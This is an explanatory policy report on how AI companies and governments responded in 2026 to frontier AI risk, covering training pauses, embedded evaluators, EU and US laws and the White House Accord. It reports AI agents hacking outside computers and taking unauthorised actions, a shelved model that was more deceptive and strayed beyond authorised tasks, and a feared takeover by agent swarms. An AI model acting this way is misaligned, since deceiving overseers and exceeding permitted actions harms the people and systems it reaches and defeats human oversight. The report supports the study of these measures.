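| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September)** | Poor results in alignment tests | An October release | Not clear | OpenAI's statements and press reports |
| **Anthropic delays pretraining (November)** | No incident, but a higher standard | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Anthropic's account, and perhaps its embedded evaluators |
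| **Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait (November)** | Concern about runaway self-improvement | Two weeks' research use of each new frontier model | Practice in pacing | Anthropic's account, and perhaps its embedded evaluators |

On 18 August, OpenAI became the first to announce a pause, which covered only some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause.

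Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. The length of the pause suggests that it had already begun when Anthropic offered its reassurance.

During the pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is better than a fixed end date, because a team that has not solved the problem has to keep working on it. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the teams met the criteria.

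### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

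This is a clearer case of voluntary precaution than the summer pauses, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had harmed any customers. Waiting also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since rivals could sell their newest models in the meantime. But it is hard to tell how much of the extra time went into fixing the fault and how much into finishing a successor that was already under way.

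### Amodei's steps and principles

In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He explained how the harm could happen, pointed to an early step that had already been observed and gave a timeframe, but he didn't give a probability.

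The September plan had three steps, each requiring more cooperation than the last. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did, but made the other two depend on others' cooperation.

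In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for US legislation:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
- Embedded evaluators check each company's safety practices from the inside.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
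- The government can slow the frontier itself.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two ways to do the last of these. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block more capable models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. A regulator can measure computing power, whereas blocking a model requires judging whether it is safe enough, and such judgments are still very uncertain. A limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies alike, but it looks like the more practical choice until regulators can reliably tell which companies are careful.

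Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new law. These terms do not fit well with the suspicion that a company asking for federal rules wants to escape stricter state ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on both state authority and liability, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

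### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but postponed it until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights. Anyone who stole the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

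Some reports, including Johnson's, describe this as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic did pause general releases of new frontier models, but in a separate decision, because the filters that detect misuse were not good enough. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. This addresses the risks of internal use, which remain even when a model is not released.

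The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a simulation in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. While the pretraining run waits, researchers keep looking for better methods, which they can use when it begins. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the postponement. The postponement could be considerably longer if large pretraining runs matter much more than the simulation assumes.

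If the estimate is right, the benefits of AI also arrive only days later. Under the earlier assumptions, a three-day slip would lead to about 50,000 deaths, compared with 700,000 for a six-week slip. A small effect on timing therefore weakens both the case for the delay and the case against it.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley answers that this "isn't just a delay", because other costly steps came with it. Anthropic moved researchers from capabilities to safety and is improving the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved. This is a good answer to anyone who judges the decision only by the length of the delay. If better security prevents the theft of a single frontier model, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later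 than they would have otherwise.

Another commenter, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. A third replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither has evidence, but someone with access to Anthropic's records of staff and computing power could check whether the pause was real.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The table shows the simulation's results for this wait, a longer wait and the pretraining delay.

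| Policy | What it postpones | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-week delay to one pretraining run** | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| **14-day wait** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| **14-day wait** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| **14-day wait** | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| **60-day wait** | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's own model and so is not an independent check on it. A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because each successive model has to wait. The total delay is still modest because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures also assume that the wait stays in place throughout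 the period of rapid self-improvement, whereas Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from the dangerous ones, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. Häggström had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate.

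People who think the danger is further away will not agree that AI development must stop. But the offer is small even by Amodei's own standard, since Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research and even the 60-day wait provides about four months. Lifland is more positive about the 14-day wait, calling its effect non-negligible and seeing some value in practising the technique before it matters more.

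### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators have less power, however, because bank supervisors have legal authority and Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. By November, they included METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Two of METR's reviews show how much the terms of its agreement with a company matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. They read only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

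METR had far better access for the assessment of research speed that it published in November. It could also tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. But the better access covered more information that Anthropic wanted to hide from competitors, so after the redactions the public got a better-informed verdict and saw less of the evidence behind it.

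Such verdicts are still valuable. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February and August risk reports, so an invited evaluator can still be critical of the company. But Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been especially useful for judging the pretraining delay. Anthropic's own governance has added little scrutiny so far. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

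### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published if-then policies, with very different triggers. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. For models that could automate AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that it might not follow the framework unless other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later.

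Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, promises to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise may not apply once another company's model makes the same attack possible.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, chose numerical limits in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about chemical and biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than a general promise. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, so a measurable limit can still be a very weak one.

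Outside scrutiny also varies. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that companies were using internally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access. xAI is not listed as a participant.

### Restraint under competition

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. RogerDearnaley illustrates the reasoning with a hypothetical in which a rushed development of advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would double the risk of disaster, from 20% to 40%.

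The conclusion can change if stopping might persuade others to stop. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95% if everyone slows down, and let *q* be the probability that rivals follow Anthropic's example. Stopping is then the better choice when

*q* × 95% + (1 − *q*) × 60% > 80%

which requires *q* to be above about 57%. If the rivals are nearly as careful as Anthropic, so that their chance of success is 75%, *q* only has to be above 25%. The case for carrying on therefore depends heavily on how much safer a company is than its competitors, and every company has a motive to overestimate that.

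Amodei's strategy is to influence competitors while continuing to develop AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators may have had this effect, since a White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. The summer pauses are weaker evidence of influence, because OpenAI announced its pause before Anthropic had disclosed one, and the hacking incidents are a simpler explanation for both.

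Leading by example also requires a company to be near the front, and Amodei admits that this speeds up the whole field. On 5 June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, and four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web. The release was consistent with Anthropic's view that companies should slow down together or not at all. But it probably had more influence than the appeal on competitors deciding whether to wait.

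Restraint may cost companies less than they fear. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading can't prove that investors welcomed the decision, but they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

Six weeks is also shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading US companies, and OpenAI was selling a newer model the month after it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither delay was long enough to show whether a company would fall behind its competitors for safety. January may be a harder test for Anthropic, because Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

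## How governments have chosen

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody had the power to enforce it. Laws are harder to abandon, but governments delay and soften them too. The EU has postponed part of its AI Act, and legislators in California and New York had to weaken the strictest bills considerably before a governor would sign them. The EU and US laws that now cover frontier models require developers to assess or disclose risks, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

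### The EU's risk tiers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable risk** | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | A ban |
| **High risk** | Software that sorts job applicants, grades exams or helps run a power grid | The provider must control and document the risks |
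| **Limited risk** | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| **Minimal risk** | Spam filters, video games | No new duties |

The burden of proof on companies is heaviest in the top tier, where a company can't avoid the ban by showing that its system is harmless. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that the system meets the requirements, though the provider usually does the assessment itself. Anyone who objects to a minimal-risk system has to rely on other laws.

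Teichmann sees the high-risk duties as proportionate and the bans as precautionary, because the bans apply before anyone has proved the harm. He compares the high-risk duties to a rule from safety engineering that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company following this rule keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is more cautious than the break-even rule. A safeguard that costs €2 million and prevents €1 million of expected harm fails the break-even rule, but a regulator might still require it because a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly excessive.

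Such a test is harder to apply to people's rights. The Act treats discrimination and loss of privacy as risks alongside physical injury, but sets no figure for how much of either is acceptable. Standards bodies and regulators will have to work that out, so nobody can yet say how strict the high-risk tier will be in practice.

Proportionality also limits regulators. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that EU law requires officials to match their demands to their aims, so the tests they impose on developers must be informative without being excessively burdensome. The European Commission made proportionality a condition of precaution in 2000. The dispute over whether the Act is precautionary or proportionate is therefore largely about labels, and the practical question is whether the benefits of each duty justify its burden.

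### Duties for the most advanced models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because sorting systems by use doesn't work for a model that can do almost anything. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new law. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These risks include loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

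The developer therefore has to produce the evidence, but the Commission has to justify any intervention. The developer's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are available if those discussions fail.

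So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

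The AI Office may be too small to use its powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models as a whole. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

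In an open letter, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, favours strict rules, but the criticism is sound, because the power to recall a model is of little use to an office that can't find out when something has gone wrong.

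### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates. High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

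The case for postponement was partly economic. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) quotes the Draghi report's warning that excessive regulation could hold EU companies back. The technical standards explaining how to comply were also not ready. Enforcing a duty before companies know how to meet it might create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

But the delay also temporarily removes protection. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves, and the delay does some of both. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program in 2027 will have fewer protections than the original Act would have provided.

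The amendment also tightened some rules by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators acted after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. They could move quickly because the harm was visible and easy to define, which is rarely true of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

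Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. The amendment left the duties for the most advanced models in place, so it is not evidence that the EU has given up on regulating catastrophic risk.

### California's two bills and New York's RAISE Act

California's experience shows that a legislature may have to weaken a bill about catastrophic risk for it to become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its milder successor, SB 53, a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

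| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **Releasing a model** | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths | Allowed if the developer publishes a report on the model |
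| **Full shutdown** | The developer had to be able to do it | No duty |
| **Outside audit** | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| **Reporting incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Largest penalty** | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

The most important loss was SB 1047's rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which would have let a court decide that a developer's precautions were inadequate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide what goes in it. A company could comply by meeting a limit as weak as the one xAI set on lying. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation also fell from $100 million to $1 million, or about ten minutes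 of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

SB 53 still has advantages over no law. A company can no longer quietly ignore its own published policy, and employees who report a catastrophic danger have legal protection. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which is where the incidents of 2026 began. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but only in ways that raise catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not have been reportable.

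Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people use them, and so could miss smaller models that are just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any fixed threshold, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the rate of improvement that Carlsmith cites, a result that took that many operations when Newsom signed SB 53 will take about a tenth as many by the end of 2027. The newest models will still exceed the threshold because developers keep using more computing power. But smaller companies will be able to match the models of 2025 without being covered, which matters if those models were already dangerous. From 2027 a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

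New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The final law drops that prohibition and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

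### Federal bills and the White House Accord

No federal law yet sets comparable duties for frontier models, and much of the argument in Washington is about whether to override the state laws that do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can set those laws aside.

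Several proposals followed in 2026:

- In June a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- The same week, OpenAI proposed turning recent and pending state laws into federal ones, which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as "reverse federalism".
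- In September senators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, the company could appeal to a federal court, and state laws would give way.
- Later that month two other senators introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could then cost $91 million.

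The Senate draft would go furthest, since it would let the government stop a release, but only if it found the model unsafe. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests. Stan's account comes from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, and the senators had published no text.

Companies argue that separate state laws would leave them with fifty sets of rules. In frontier safety, this problem is small so far because the two main state laws are nearly alike. Replacing these laws with an equally strong federal one would simplify compliance and protect people in every state, but overriding them without a replacement would remove the only binding American rules written for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

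The executive branch has relied on voluntary measures. On taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, including its requirement that developers report safety tests. Seventeen months later, he signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

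1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one before it. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team is meant to prevent that.

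The accord creates no legal requirements, and a company that ignores it risks only its reputation. Trump, who has resisted calls for new safety rules, called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The text leaves room for later legislation, which may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still expect the patchwork of state laws to survive.

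### China and international agreements

China puts more of the burden on developers than the EU or the United States does, at least for chatbots. Under rules from 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A technical standard calls for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. These rules mostly govern what chatbots say, including about politics, so they offer little protection against a model that escapes its operators' control.

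According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover training and internal use as well as public release. They are still only a plan, and how much they reduce catastrophic risk will depend on what developers have to test for.

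International measures are even weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help, because a fault in one company's agents may also exist in another's.

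Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The EU is also seeking a global pact. Neither effort has produced an agreement, and one that left out the United States or China would not cover most of the leading developers.

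### What the rules cost and prevent

Most published figures for the cost of AI rules are forecasts. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) predicted that its package of digital reforms, which covered data and privacy as well as AI, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Eunews (2025) reports a forecast that simpler AI documentation would save smaller companies at least €225 million a year. Both figures come from the Commission, which proposed the changes, and they cover savings on paperwork but not inventions that companies gave up.

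Industry estimates can be much higher. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, predicted that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study said the estimate greatly overstated how much AI the high-risk rules would cover. The Act had not yet passed, so neither side could measure its actual costs.

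The best measured evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, rather than from an AI law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after the law took effect. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. This is good evidence that rules can suppress innovation, particularly by small companies, and a reason to worry about the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It is much weaker evidence about rules for frontier models, which apply to a few very large companies.

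For those companies, the direct expense is probably small. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue hired 50 compliance staff at $500,000 each, it would spend $25 million a year, or 0.05% of its revenue. These staffing figures are invented, but even ten times that expense would be only 0.5% of revenue. A rule that delayed releases would be far more expensive, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes a waiting period.

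Share prices are also a poor measure. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith. The fall reflected what investors expected to happen, which may have been stricter AI rules or limits on data centres.

There is even less evidence that these rules have prevented harm. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect, and California's law is less than a year old. The EU's duties for advanced models did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until August. Companies also tend to sell the same models everywhere, so researchers have no unregulated country to use for comparison, whereas they could use Italy for the Year 2000 bug.

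The Digital Omnibus may accidentally help researchers measure the effects of regulation. From December 2027 to August 2028, high-risk duties will apply to uses such as hiring but not yet to AI inside regulated products. Researchers could compare how errors, complaints and new products change in the two groups over those eight months. They would need to start collecting data before December 2027, and the groups differ in other ways, but the results would be better evidence than either side has now.

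The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Burden of proof | Trigger | Enforcement | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU high-risk rules (from December 2027)** | Provider establishes compliance before sale | Use in a listed field or product | National authorities and the AI Office; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | List of uses every year; whole Act by August 2029 |
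| **EU rules for the most advanced models** | Provider assesses and reduces risks; Commission justifies intervention | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | AI Office; fines of up to 3% of turnover, recall | Whole Act by August 2029 |
| **California's SB 53** | Developer discloses; state proves a violation | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Every year from January 2027 |
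| **New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | Developer discloses; state proves a violation | Close to California's | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | No fixed date |
| **White House Accord** | Company answers to its own auditors and board | Training or deploying a frontier model | None | None |
| **China's chatbot rules** | Developer passes an assessment before launch | Public service that could influence opinion | Regulators can suspend the service | No fixed date; new legislation planned |
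| **Paris Call** | No legal burden on anyone | A serious incident, for shared alerts | None | None |

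## How prominent figures' statements shift the balance

A prominent person's statement can give companies and governments evidence about AI, put pressure on them, or both. A warning with no new information may still lead to a law, and officials may ignore a warning that reveals a real fault.

### Reading a statement as evidence

To judge a statement as evidence, a listener can ask what the speaker is in a position to know, what they gain or lose by speaking, and how likely they were to say the same thing if it were false. The answers combine into a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of the claim as it did with the test incidents of 2026:

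likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim is true) / P(statement | claim is false)

The claim should be something the speaker could have seen. Nobody has inside knowledge of whether AI will cause human extinction, but an employee may well know whether a company is skipping safety work to keep up with its rivals. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1:3) that the leading companies are seriously cutting corners. The probabilities in the table are invented.

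| Statement | Probability if they are cutting corners | Probability if they are not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A particular researcher resigns with a public warning** | 0.08% | 0.02% | 4 | 57% |
| **A chief executive warns about AI** | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 33% |
| **A chip seller calls the warnings overblown** | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 23% |
| **A politician calls the warnings a hoax** | 60% | 64% | 0.94 | 24% |

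A researcher who loses a job by warning about AI has seen the work up close. An AI company's chief executive knows even more, but has other reasons to warn people, such as attracting recruits who care about safety. A chip seller would lose sales if AI development slowed, and so would probably dismiss the warnings whether or not they were right. A politician relies on briefings and has elections to think about.

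A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence than one that serves it. If the chip seller had a 3% chance of warning about corner-cutting that was happening and a 0.5% chance of giving the same warning when it wasn't, a warning would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the estimate to 67%. A safety campaigner who says that a company's precautions are adequate deserves more attention than the company's press office saying the same thing.

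The researcher's ratio of 4 is too high for most real cases because it applies to someone the listener picked in advance, and in practice people hear about whoever resigns. If the companies employ 5,000 researchers with the probabilities in the table, the chance that at least one resigns with a warning is 98% if the companies are cutting corners and 63% if they are not. The ratio is therefore only about 1.6, and the estimate rises to 34%. Three or more such resignations would have a ratio of about 9.5 if the researchers decided independently, but they may not have, since one resignation can encourage the next.

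### Marketing, regulation and revenue

Sceptics often call AI warnings advertising, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a *Politico* poll in which 26% of Americans saw AI leaders' warnings this way. About half thought the leaders believed what they were saying.

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, accepts that the insiders are sincere but says their warnings still feed a cycle of hype. He also thinks sincerity is a poor reason to believe them. He argues that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He goes too far in treating the movement as a cult,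 but people who have read the same essays can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect insiders to talk about their technology's power and keep quiet about their own company's faults. Sam Altman's general remarks about the end of the world fit that pattern fairly well. Advertising doesn't explain as easily why Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of acting irresponsibly, or why a senior colleague who still worked there agreed with him.

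Some people also suspect that companies want regulations that would burden smaller competitors. Altman's record gives this some support. In May 2023 he suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The theory fits Amodei's proposals on liability and state laws less well.

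People who dismiss the danger have motives too. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from chips for data centres, and in 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Such remarks are worth verifying. After Coxon resigned, a quotation circulated in which Huang called Coxon's warning "outlandish", but paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, could not find a primary source for it.

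A speaker's motive can make a statement weaker evidence without making it false. If Huang, who sells chips, would dismiss the danger whether or not it was real, his dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither lower nor raise the listener's estimate of the danger. Similarly, the fact that a warning helps a company sell its product is no reason to think the product is safe. The listener has to look at the arguments and evidence instead.

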